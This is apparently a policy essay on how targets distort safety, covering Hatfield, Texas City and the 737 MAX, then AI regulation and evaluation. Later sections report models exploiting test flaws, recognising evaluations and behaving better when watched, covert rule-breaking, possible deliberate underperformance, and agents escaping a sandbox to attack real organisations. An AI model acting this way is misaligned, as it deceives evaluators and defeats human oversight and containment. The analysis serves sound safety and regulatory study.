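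Railtrack could count delays easily, but nobody had a national count of cracked rails. Each contractor kept its own records, according to Rail Engineer. On the night of the crash, engineers had to search those records to find out how many other rails had similar cracks.

A temporary speed limit would have reduced the danger at once, but it would have added to Railtrack's delay figures every day until workers replaced the rail. Suppose Railtrack had limited trains to 20 mph for half a mile. Each train would have lost about 74 seconds, plus the time needed to slow down and speed up again. With 100 trains a day, that would have added two hours to the daily delay figures. Railtrack had no comparable figure for the risk of leaving trains at full speed.

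Engineers knew about the cracking long before the crash, as accounts by Kemp, in *Revisiting the causes of the Hatfield Rail Crash*, and the North Mymms History Project's *The 'Welham Green curve'* (2023) show:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About January 1999 | Someone identifies a faulty rail at the site, according to the later prosecution |
| December 1999 | A letter warns that Railtrack's track standard does not guard against this kind of cracking |
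| Early 2000 | Engineers review the whole line and rank the curve among their highest priorities |
| April 2000 | Engineers bring the replacement forward from May, and new rail arrives on 28 April |
| 17 October 2000 | The old rail breaks, with the new one still lying beside the track |

Work at a nearby site overran and delayed the replacement, possibly into 2001. Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era* adds that Railtrack scheduled such work to minimise its delay penalties.

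The clearest evidence about the target comes from the official 2006 report, as Adrian Gray describes it in a book quoted by the North Mymms History Project. By his account, the report found that performance dominated Railtrack's decisions, that train delay was the company's most significant target, and that it was markedly reluctant to impose speed limits. But the underlying causes that the investigation formally identified were that Balfour Beatty had failed to manage inspection and maintenance effectively and that Railtrack had failed to manage Balfour Beatty.

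The rails were also difficult to inspect. Staff on the curve could see an approaching 115 mph express for only about four seconds, so they often examined the rails from the side of the track. Railtrack's own checks were weak too. One of its quality standards managers told investigators, "I do not have knowledge of railway engineering nor railway safety".

Kemp puts much of the blame on privatisation, which left no single organisation responsible for how trains and track affected each other. Over several decades, engineers had made trains faster, more powerful and stiffer in their suspension. All of these changes can crack rails, but nobody had studied their combined effect. Kemp has an interest in the question because he was engineering director of the company that designed the train's locomotive. Still, later spending supports his view that the maintenance budget was too small. Network Rail,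 which replaced Railtrack, renewed much more track, with a 200% increase in public subsidy. The delay payments probably worsened a shortage of money and expertise that would have existed anyway.

The derailment cost Railtrack far more than it had saved by avoiding delays. Railtrack imposed more than 1,800 emergency speed restrictions afterwards and collapsed financially within a year. Balfour Beatty was fined £10 million, which a court later cut to £7.5 million, Building reported. A company that foresaw the derailment would have replaced the rail, but Railtrack's managers had to account for delays every day and did not know when a rail would break.

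### Rail accidents after privatisation

The accident record as a whole is evidence against the view that commercial pressure made the railway more dangerous, although the Hatfield accident seems to support it. Andrew Evans, a professor of transport risk at Imperial College London, examined almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003 in *Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*.

British Rail, the former state operator, had reduced accidents per train-kilometre in every main class of accident over the 27 years to 1993. Evans extended those trends beyond 1993 and compared them with the actual accident rates. The comparison was demanding because a private railway that kept accidents at their 1993 rate would have done worse than the trends.

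Most types of rail accident declined faster after privatisation than before. BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007) reports Evans's estimate that about 150 people probably survived who would have died in crashes if the earlier trends had continued. The estimate accounts for the crashes that did happen, including Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999, which together killed 38 people. The rail analyst Christian Wolmar disagreed and said privatisation had contributed to crashes.

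Both could be right, because Evans measured the net change in all accidents, while delay payments mainly affected track work and speed limits. If broken rails accounted for a tenth of the deaths expected on the old trend, and the payments doubled those deaths while all others fell by 30%, total deaths would still fall by 17%. The trend also cannot show how much of the improvement came from privatisation, since British Rail might have bought better trains and signals too.

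The Hatfield derailment alone is weak evidence that broken rails had become more dangerous. If a fatal accident of this kind happens once in 30 years on average, any ten-year period has about a 28% chance of containing at least one. Broken rails are much more common, so their number is more informative. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Track record* reports that two months before Hatfield, the regulator Tom Winsor expressed alarm at the rise in broken rails and found Railtrack's performance "significantly worse" than that of comparable networks. Misreporting made the cause of the rise hard to establish, but the rise is still better evidence of a track problem than the crash alone.

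Evans reviewed rail reforms in Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and Europe and found no evidence that they had harmed safety, although there were few studies. According to The Independent's *Report slates railways for being `risk averse'*, consultants working for the government reported during the Hatfield trial in 2005 that the disasters had made Britain's railway over-cautious. Excessive caution also endangers passengers, because slow or cancelled trains send some of them onto the roads, where travel is more dangerous.

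### Low injury rates at Texas City

A measure of safety misled managers at BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 170.

BP had concentrated on *personal safety*, which concerns accidents such as slips and falls, and its injury rates had improved. *Process safety* concerns the plant itself. EHS Today's *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership* (2007) reports a definition of it as preventing events such as leaks, equipment faults, excess pressure and corrosion.

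BP formed and paid for a panel to examine its five American refineries after an urgent recommendation from the Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. The panel, chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had treated falling injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007, quoted in Izundu). Consultants working for the panel found that staff ignored thinning pipes, tested equipment late or badly, and failed to learn from near misses, according to ISHN's *Report details safety shortcomings at BP refineries*.

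A plant's injury rate can fall while the plant becomes much more dangerous. Suppose a refinery cuts its injuries from 40 to 20 a year while its yearly chance of a major explosion rises from 1 in 500 to 1 in 50. Managers will see the drop in injuries within months, but even at the higher risk there is a 98% chance that the next year will pass without an explosion.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the explosion itself and put more weight on money. It found that BP had aimed to cut budgets by 25% in 1999 and by another 25% in 2005, although much of the refinery's equipment was in disrepair. The refinery had also reduced training and staffing. Cost counted for about half of its bonus scheme and safety for about a tenth. The only safety measure was the injury rate, so staff could earn the full safety bonus without inspecting any pipes.

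More immediate failures also contributed. Instruments gave false readings, and operators had worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. BP had placed contractors' trailers close to the unit, and the people who died were in or near them. Better measures of safety might have exposed the equipment faults and tiredness, but correcting them would still have cost money.

The panel recommended combining counts of past failures with *leading indicators*, which measure conditions that precede accidents. The CSB also called for new safety indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard with four tiers:

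| Tier | What companies count |
|---|---|
| 1 | Releases of dangerous material with serious consequences |
| 2 | Smaller releases |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems, such as a pressure relief valve opening |
| 4 | Weaknesses in operation and management, such as overdue inspections or incomplete training |

Large releases are hard to hide but happen too rarely to guide managers from month to month. Overdue inspections are common enough, but a manager can reduce the count by granting extensions without inspecting anything. Using all four tiers makes problems harder to hide, because a plant with few overdue inspections but frequent leaks would look suspicious.

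### Approving the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, approved the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

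Boeing was in a hurry because Airbus was already selling a competing aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by Democratic staff, states that "schedule pressure was visible to all Boeing employees" on the programme, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

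Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed that training. A fuller description of MCAS might have led the FAA to require more training, and Boeing left the software out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing could closely track dates, costs and training requirements, but it had much weaker evidence of how ordinary pilots would react if MCAS malfunctioned. It assumed they would recognise and correct the problem within about four seconds. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic.

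The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees check on the agency's behalf that a design meets the rules, a practice called *delegation*. The FAA needs their expertise, but they have a conflict of interest like that of Gujarat's pollution auditors, because the company they assess pays them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents who did this work said they had felt undue pressure.

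Boeing set these goals itself, so the case is weaker evidence about regulatory targets than Stafford or Hatfield. It shows more clearly how a separate safety check can weaken when the people doing it are company employees working under pressure. The chairs of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and grossly insufficient FAA oversight (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Republicans on the committee called the report partisan. Indonesian investigators also found maintenance errors made before the first crash.

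Congress required the FAA to measure its certification work in the FAA Reauthorization Act, which became law on 5 October 2018. The MAX was already in service, and the FAA had approved it 19 months earlier, so the act's metrics cannot have affected that decision. The act required the FAA to set objectives and track its progress on eliminating certification delays, shortening approval times and making full use of delegation. The FAA also had to track its progress on maintaining and improving safety, but it can measure months of delay far more easily than a small change in crash risk.

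The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 limited how far the FAA could pursue full delegation. It required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who would act on its behalf, and introduced penalties for interfering with these employees. The FAA also had to check the assumptions about human behaviour behind critical design features before delegating decisions about those features. A high rate of delegation was therefore no longer enough to show good performance.

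### A limit on 737 production

In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Workers had removed it during production to repair nearby rivets, then put it back without four bolts. The FAA responded by limiting Boeing's production to 38 MAX aircraft a month, so that the company would put safety and quality ahead of speed.

In May 2024 Boeing gave the FAA a plan to improve quality, and the FAA began to track six indicators:

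- the share of workers whom Boeing judged proficient at their jobs
- hours spent correcting suppliers' faults
- shortages of parts from suppliers
- total hours spent on rework
- unfinished jobs that moved down the production line with the aircraft
- defects that earlier checks had missed

All six are leading indicators, and several relate directly to the blowout, because repairs and jobs done out of sequence give workers more chances to leave something out. The problems they measure are also much more common than accidents, so the FAA can see a change within weeks.

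The FAA's limit on Boeing's output works more like a minimum safety standard than the usual incentive, because Boeing cannot increase output at all until the FAA is satisfied with its production system. Under Pilgrim's formula, by contrast, a nuclear plant could offset a worse safety score by producing more power.

AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing's Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says* reports that the FAA lifted the limit in October 2025 and allowed 42 aircraft a month, then approved 47 in May 2026 after inspectors had reviewed the production lines. The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* says a cap of 42 was still in force before the May approval. In both accounts, Boeing needed the FAA's consent for each increase. Together, the increases raised the permitted rate by 24%.

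Boeing plans to raise production by five aircraft at a time, about six months apart, so that inspectors have time to see whether defects rise at the new rate. Chief executive Kelly Ortberg acknowledged that Boeing's Renton factory could not build 57 a month under its current safety and quality processes, so the company is opening another line in Everett. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit in November 2026 before it could deliver aircraft from that line and speed up production.

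In July 2026, after an eight-month review, the FAA also restored Boeing's delegated authority to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, according to *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026). These certificates confirm that an individual aircraft is fit to fly, so the decision did not let Boeing approve its own designs.

It is hard to tell how much the limit improved safety. Boeing did not reach 38 aircraft a month until 2025, so for over a year the limit affected its plans more than its output. After the May 2026 approval, slow wing production delayed a steady rate of 47, according to Airways Magazine's *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX*. The indicators also give a company a reason to leave rework unrecorded, because recording less can earn it permission to build more, so the FAA's own factory inspections remain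 essential.

### Organisations that had no disaster

Inquiries start with a disaster and work backwards, which makes targets look more dangerous than they may be. Every English emergency department had the four-hour target, so an inquiry into any failing hospital would have found it, whether or not it had contributed to the failure. Gruber and colleagues estimated that the same target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%, though they studied a later period. The target could have saved many patients across England while harming some in a badly staffed department in Stafford.

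A letter warning of cracked rails also looks more decisive after a derailment. Railtrack's engineers had named several priority sites, but only one rail caused deaths. To judge how unreasonable the delay was, investigators would need to know how often engineers issued such warnings and how often the rails held. If 100 equally urgent warnings led to one derailment, each delay carried a 1% risk. That risk may well be unacceptable, but the managers who allowed it would not have felt that disaster was certain.

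Investigators also know that an accident happened, and may give too much weight to whatever preceded it. Witnesses have reason to blame targets, because a manager who says that a distant ministry demanded savings looks less culpable than one who ignored patients. Documents written before the accident are therefore more reliable than later testimony, although they still come only from places where something went wrong.

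The Baker panel partly avoided this selection by examining all five of BP's American refineries, not just Texas City, where the explosion happened. It found material deficiencies in process safety at every one. Counting explosions would have missed the danger at the other four, so a lack of disasters is poor evidence that targets are harmless. But the panel did not compare BP with companies that had different bonuses or budgets, so it could not show how much of the danger came from BP's targets.

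An inquiry could compare the organisation that had the accident with a few similar ones that did not. For Stafford, investigators might have chosen hospitals with the same savings target and waiting times, then checked whether they had cut as many nurses and how their patients fared. Even a small comparison would help to show whether the target was harmful or the hospital was badly run.

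## What AI regulators are asked to deliver, and how AI safety is measured

Accident inquiries rely on documents that show what managers had to deliver. Governments have already published many such documents about AI, including plans, laws and letters to regulators. These show what officials have chosen to count, but not whether those choices have made anyone less safe.

None of the main British, European or American texts sets a numerical target for AI safety. Some of them instead create or rely on a *safety duty*, a legal obligation that requires someone to assess or reduce a risk but sets no value that must be met. British railway companies, for example, must manage the risks of new software, though nobody has set them a target for doing so.

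### Growth reporting by British regulators

The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), written by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford, made 50 recommendations. Two were to expand public computing for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030 and to find at least five valuable public datasets to release. Another was that every regulator should report each year on how it had enabled AI-driven innovation and growth. The reports were to include how long the regulator took to publish guidance and decide on licences, and what resources it gave to AI work.

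The plan proposed no similar figures for harm. It did recommend more funding for the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and it wanted departments to ask their regulators to enable "safe AI innovation".

The plan set no required values for the regulators' figures, so they are monitoring indicators. But it suggested a consequence for poor results. If regulators still lacked the incentive to promote innovation, it recommended that the government consider a central body with a "higher risk tolerance". This body could license trials of AI products, overriding a sector's rules, and would take on liability for the risks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an agent who bears the losses has a reason to be careful, but here taxpayers would presumably pay for them.

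Clifford's main reason was that underinvesting in AI seemed much riskier than overinvesting. He also argued that bad regulation could keep useful AI out of medicine, while clear rules would give businesses the confidence to invest.

The government acted on the reporting proposal a year later. In *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026), the ministers for technology and business, wrote to regulators asking for a plan by May 2026 and then yearly reports on innovation and growth with "transparent metrics". The letter went to 19 regulators, according to the UK government. It described public confidence in safety as a condition for people to adopt AI, but suggested no way to measure safety. The regulators could choose their own metrics, so any of them could add one for safety.

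The Office of Rail and Road's *Safe AI Innovation Action Plan 2026* (2026) shows how one of them replied. The office regulates the costs and safety of Britain's railways, and it promised six actions, each with a target date. The first was a strategy under which railway companies are to manage digital risks, including those from AI, like any other safety risk. The second was new guidance on how existing safety law applies to AI. A review had found that few people in the industry knew about the existing guidance and standards.

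These two actions count as progress on innovation and could also make the railway safer, so here the two aims seem to support each other. The office's other actions include studying how AI could improve the quality and speed of its own decisions on new trains and track. But all six targets are dates for finishing a piece of work, so the office could easily meet them even if its guidance were poor.

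Other regulators may change little. Breeden and Woods (2026), replying for the Bank of England and its banking supervisor, noted that safe AI innovation had already been a focus of their work for several years.

### A target for less paperwork

The regulators also work under a broader target the government set in March 2025, when it promised to cut businesses' yearly cost of complying with regulatory paperwork by 25% before the end of the Parliament. The UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Update and Next Steps* put that cost at £22.4 billion, so the required saving is £5.6 billion. By July 2026, officials had identified £2.6 billion of savings and £0.6 billion of new burdens, according to the UK government's *Regulation Action Plan Progress Report* (2026). They had already delivered three-quarters of the resulting net saving of about £2 billion.

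The way officials calculate the saving could affect safety rules. If a new duty to report AI incidents cost businesses £10 million a year, it would presumably add £10 million to the burden, but the harm it prevented would not be counted. A minister could still decide that the duty was worthwhile, but would have to cut £10 million of business costs elsewhere to stay on course for the target. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending, found that the government had not divided the target between departments, so the pressure on any one department may be weak.

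Ministers now review each main regulator's performance in person, publish its results on a dashboard and agree "Growth Goals" with it. Some of these goals are about speed. For example, the medicines regulator and the body that assesses medicines for the health service expect to cut the time between a medicine's approval and its use by three to six months. A planned Regulating for Growth Bill would also strengthen regulators' legal duty to consider economic growth.

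The government gives practical reasons for these goals. A ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *New Approach to Ensure Regulations and Regulators Support Growth* (2025) cites studies that put the cost of red tape as high as 3% to 4% of national income. In 2024, only 41% of businesses trusted regulators' advice and only 36% could easily find guidance. The UK government's *New approach to ensure regulators and regulation support growth* (2025) also accepts that regulation protects people from health risks and from harm at work. None of these documents shows that the goals have made a regulator less careful.

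### No British law for the most advanced models

Existing law covers many uses of AI, including medical devices, lending and recruitment, but it does not deal specifically with the safety of *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose systems. *Guardrails for growth*, a November 2026 report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for these models. The first was the lack of definitions of acceptable harm and risk thresholds. No one can set a meaningful safety target until acceptable risk has been defined.

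The AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, does much of the testing. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and by January 2026 it had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 frontier models, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the original plan. These figures describe how much testing the institute does, not how safe the models are. The institute cannot stop a company from releasing a model, and the committee pointed out that it is not a regulator and that companies give it access voluntarily.

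Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs on 30 November that international principles should come before a British AI law. He hopes the G20 countries will agree on them in November 2027, but accepted that safeguards might be needed sooner, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The government has no timetable for a law. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles, including human control of AI and independent checks on developers. None of the four includes a number, but the AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed standards for discussion.

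### Europe's duties, its compute threshold and the postponement

In *A simpler and faster Europe* (2025), the European Commission also set itself the target of cutting administrative burdens by at least 25% for all companies and at least 35% for small and medium-sized ones by the end of its term in 2029. It valued the overall cut at €37.5 billion a year. Its reason was that complicated rules were partly why European companies were losing ground to foreign competitors.

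Unlike Britain, the EU has a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024. The act bans some uses of AI and imposes safety duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. Providers must identify the risks, reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable, make human oversight possible, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. The act does not define "acceptable" or "appropriate" in numbers.

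The act does use a number to decide which general-purpose models get the most attention. It presumes that a model poses a *systemic risk* if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A common estimate of the operations needed to train a model is 6 × the number of parameters (its adjustable values) × the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold.

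The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the act's threshold for training computation, so a developer might not escape classification by training slightly less. A developer above the threshold can also argue that its model is not a systemic risk. The larger weakness is that the threshold measures the computation used to train a model rather than the model's capability or safety. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from the same computation, and two models trained with the same amount can differ greatly in how safely they behave. The threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but it would be a poor safety target.

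In July 2026 the EU delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The National Law Review reports that the law moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had proposed a delay mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply were not ready.

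Postponing a duty affects safety differently from leaving out a target. Until December 2027, a company that sells software for screening job applicants does not have to meet the act's high-risk requirements, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. If the standards were missing, the delay may reduce safety only slightly, because companies could not have been sure how to comply. Its effect would depend on what companies do in the meantime, which cannot be determined from the law alone.

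The Omnibus also added bans. According to the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent are banned from 2 December 2026. Another law firm, Cobalt, notes that the act's transparency duties still applied from August 2026. The National Law Review therefore warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a general pause.

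### American deadlines and a voluntary accord

President Trump began his second term in January 2025 by ordering officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes how his administration became more cautious in 2026. An executive order of 2 June, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, aimed to promote innovation while strengthening government and private computer systems against attack. It gave one federal committee 30 days to prioritise the defence of national security systems.

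The order also asked companies for access to advanced models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the access period was about a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Companies benefit from the shorter wait, but reviewers have about a third of the time to find problems. The comparison with American drug deadlines is limited because the AI framework is voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, according to Fortune (2026).

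The government kept the framework confidential, so outsiders could not judge it or know what specific safety thresholds, if any, reviewers had. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president in September to publish it.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, but no court can enforce these promises. Trump justified avoiding stronger measures by saying he would never "stifle" AI. A company could keep every promise in the accord while its models became more dangerous, although a good auditor would make that harder to hide.

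The table separates legal duties from voluntary commitments, and both from targets.

| Official text | What it quantifies | Safety target, duty or neither |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Opportunities Action Plan, 2025 | Public computing (20 times more by 2030); regulators' speed and resources | Neither, but recommends funding for safety research |
| UK letter to 19 regulators, January 2026 | A plan by May 2026 and yearly metrics on growth | Neither, but existing safety duties continue |
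| UK regulation action plan, 2025 | A 25% cut in paperwork costs | Neither |
| EU simplification targets, 2025 | Cuts of 25%, or 35% for smaller companies | Neither |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ operations, to identify models for closer attention | Duty |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI, 2026 | New start dates | Postpones some duties and adds two bans |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Deadlines for agencies; about a month of early access to models | Neither for developers, whose participation is voluntary |
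| White House accord, September 2026 | No safety measure | Neither, only voluntary commitments |

A duty to reduce risk, unlike a target, can cover dangers that nobody has yet learned to measure, which is a good argument for preferring duties here. But somebody still has to decide whether a developer has met the duty, and for frontier models that decision depends heavily on tests.

### One model, three scores

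METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced AI models, produces a widely cited measure of their ability called the *time horizon*. A model with a time horizon of two hours succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026 METR published three estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The estimates differed because METR scored the model's attempts in different ways. METR did not regard the figures as robust. It had already said that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and the two higher estimates exceed that limit.

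Scorers have to decide how to count an attempt in which a model gets the required result by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. They could count it as a failure because the model did not do the work, count it as a success because the result met the stated condition, or leave it out.

An invented example shows how much the scoring of exploits can matter. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It completes 50 properly, fails 30 and exploits a flaw on the other 20. Suppose also that its success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time task length doubles, however the scorers treat those 20 attempts.

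| Treatment of the 20 attempts | Success rate at 16 hours | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50 of 100 (50%) | 16 hours |
| Leave out | 50 of 80 (62.5%) | About 91 hours |
| Count as successes | 70 of 100 (70%) | 256 hours |

The time horizon becomes 16 times longer when the success rate changes by only 20 percentage points. When the curve is this flat, task length has to double several times before the success rate falls to 50%.

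If a regulator required extra safeguards for models with a time horizon above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would need them under two of METR's estimates but not under the third. A developer would then have a strong interest in how the test is scored. The regulator could reduce this problem by fixing the scoring rules before the test and publishing the result under each reasonable alternative. METR published all three estimates, which makes the uncertainty visible.

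The time horizon also measures ability rather than safety. A model that can work alone for a long time could do more damage if it misbehaved, but it might also be better at following instructions. The attempts that exploit flaws may be better evidence about safety than the final score, because they are a form of gaming.

### Models that recognise a test

Testing a model is much cheaper than testing an aircraft, since a computer can run thousands of tests in a day. But by the 3/*n* rule, 30,000 tests without a failure exclude only failure rates above about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a service answering 10 million requests a day could fail 1,000 times daily. The calculation also assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

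*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. Many tests have recognisable features, such as implausibly convenient evidence of wrongdoing or a company with an invented name. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning it had an 83% chance of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5, and humans scored 0.92.

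A model's awareness that it is being tested can increase during training. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI found that the share of cases showing this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. Researchers usually look for it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they can miss a model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it there.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of cases that it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If the share of tests it recognises rose from 2% to 20.6%, the misbehaviour rate that evaluators measure would fall from 4.9% to 4.0%. The model would seem to have improved by about a fifth, although its behaviour in real use had not changed. If it recognised 80% of tests, the measured rate would be only 1%.

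Recognising a test seems to change how models behave. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI models not to break rules secretly or hide information. The rate of these covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for one model, o3. But the researchers also found evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, so some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests.

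Anthropic tried to estimate how much evaluation awareness was improving the test results of Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the model's 2025 system card, researchers suppressed the internal signals that seemed to represent being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests, though Anthropic still judged it better behaved overall than its predecessors. This suggests that evaluation awareness made the results look better but didn't account for all of the improvement over earlier models. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, and suppressing a few signals may not have removed the awareness completely.

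By 2026 the problem was affecting whether evaluators could reach a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research ran preliminary tests but gave no formal assessment. Apollo did not expect to learn much without substantial further experiments, because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look less safe than it is. The model might behave badly in an obviously artificial scenario because it treats it as fiction. In a test of dangerous abilities, however, it might look safer by deliberately doing worse than it can. Evaluators who see that a model has recognised a test therefore know that the result is less reliable, but they can't always tell whether it overstates or understates the model's safety.

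### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. Volkswagen installed software in about 11 million diesel cars worldwide to detect official emissions tests from signs such as the car's speed, the steering wheel's position and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and turned them down afterwards. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

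The tests measured exhaust accurately, but they followed a fixed routine that the software could recognise. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by putting portable equipment on cars and driving them on ordinary roads. The EU later added road tests to its own requirements.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, but an AI developer may have no such intention. A model can learn to recognise tests during training because it encounters many of them, or because behaving well in them earns it a reward. Punishing dishonest companies would therefore not be enough. Researchers can also measure a car's nitrogen oxides on any road with a sensor, but AI evaluators have no direct equivalent and may have to read a long record of a model's work to decide whether it deceived anyone. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in ordinary use should still help,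 as it did with diesel cars.

### When the test itself is unsafe

A test can also be too much like real use. In 2026, models in cybersecurity evaluations reached real organisations because the tests were misconfigured. Containment failed while evaluators were scoring the models' capability.

A regulator cannot tell from a capability score whether a test stayed within its limits. The laboratory has to measure containment separately and be willing to report its own failure. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak controls on training, internal use and containment among the ten gaps it identified. Rules that apply only when a company releases a model would not cover harm done during testing.

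## Measurement that could protect safety in AI oversight

Experience in older industries suggests six designs that could protect safety where AI regulators have targets only for speed, cost or growth. Nobody seems to have tested any of them on AI developers in a controlled trial, so most of the evidence comes from reactors, factories, hospitals and aircraft.

| Design | Failure it addresses | What it could measure in AI |
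|---|---|---|
| Safety floor enforced by a separate body | A company trades safety for output | Whether a model in training can reach the internet |
| Safety indicator paired with each speed or cost target | Officials see the gain but not the loss | Serious faults that a fast review missed |
| Weaker rewards, null zones and long averages | A tiny change in a score has large consequences | A regulator's decision times over three years |
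| Protected near-miss reporting | People keep quiet about mistakes | Escapes from test environments that did no harm |
| Random audits by auditors the developer neither chooses nor pays | Auditors please their client | A random sample of records of what AI agents did |
| Limits lifted only on safety evidence | A company expands before anyone knows whether the system is safe | Failures during limited use |

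### Floors that a good score cannot offset

The owner of the Pilgrim reactor could make up for a worse safety score by producing more power. A minimum safety standard removes that option. Results from the American inspection lotteries suggest that safety rules prevent more harm when inspectors visit. For AI, the minimum standard would for now have to be a condition that an inspector can check rather than a maximum probability of disaster, because nobody can measure that probability and governments have not agreed on an acceptable level.

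OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) recommends one such condition, that developers now train frontier models without live internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inspector could check compliance from network settings and traffic records, and good results elsewhere would not excuse a breach.

No separate body enforces this condition. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release to customers, but the reviewers work for OpenAI and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the companies it compared had set conditions for halting development or deployment, but that they might revise their policies over time, so a company could weaken its own conditions.

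Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body by early 2027, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The body would be more separate from each company than an internal committee is, but if its founders control it, they will still be setting their own rules.

A fixed condition can also go out of date. A rule written before July 2026 might well have required only a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. OpenAI's agents escaped theirs through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticises the company's restructuring. Whoever enforces the condition therefore needs the power to tighten it quickly and enough engineers to know when.

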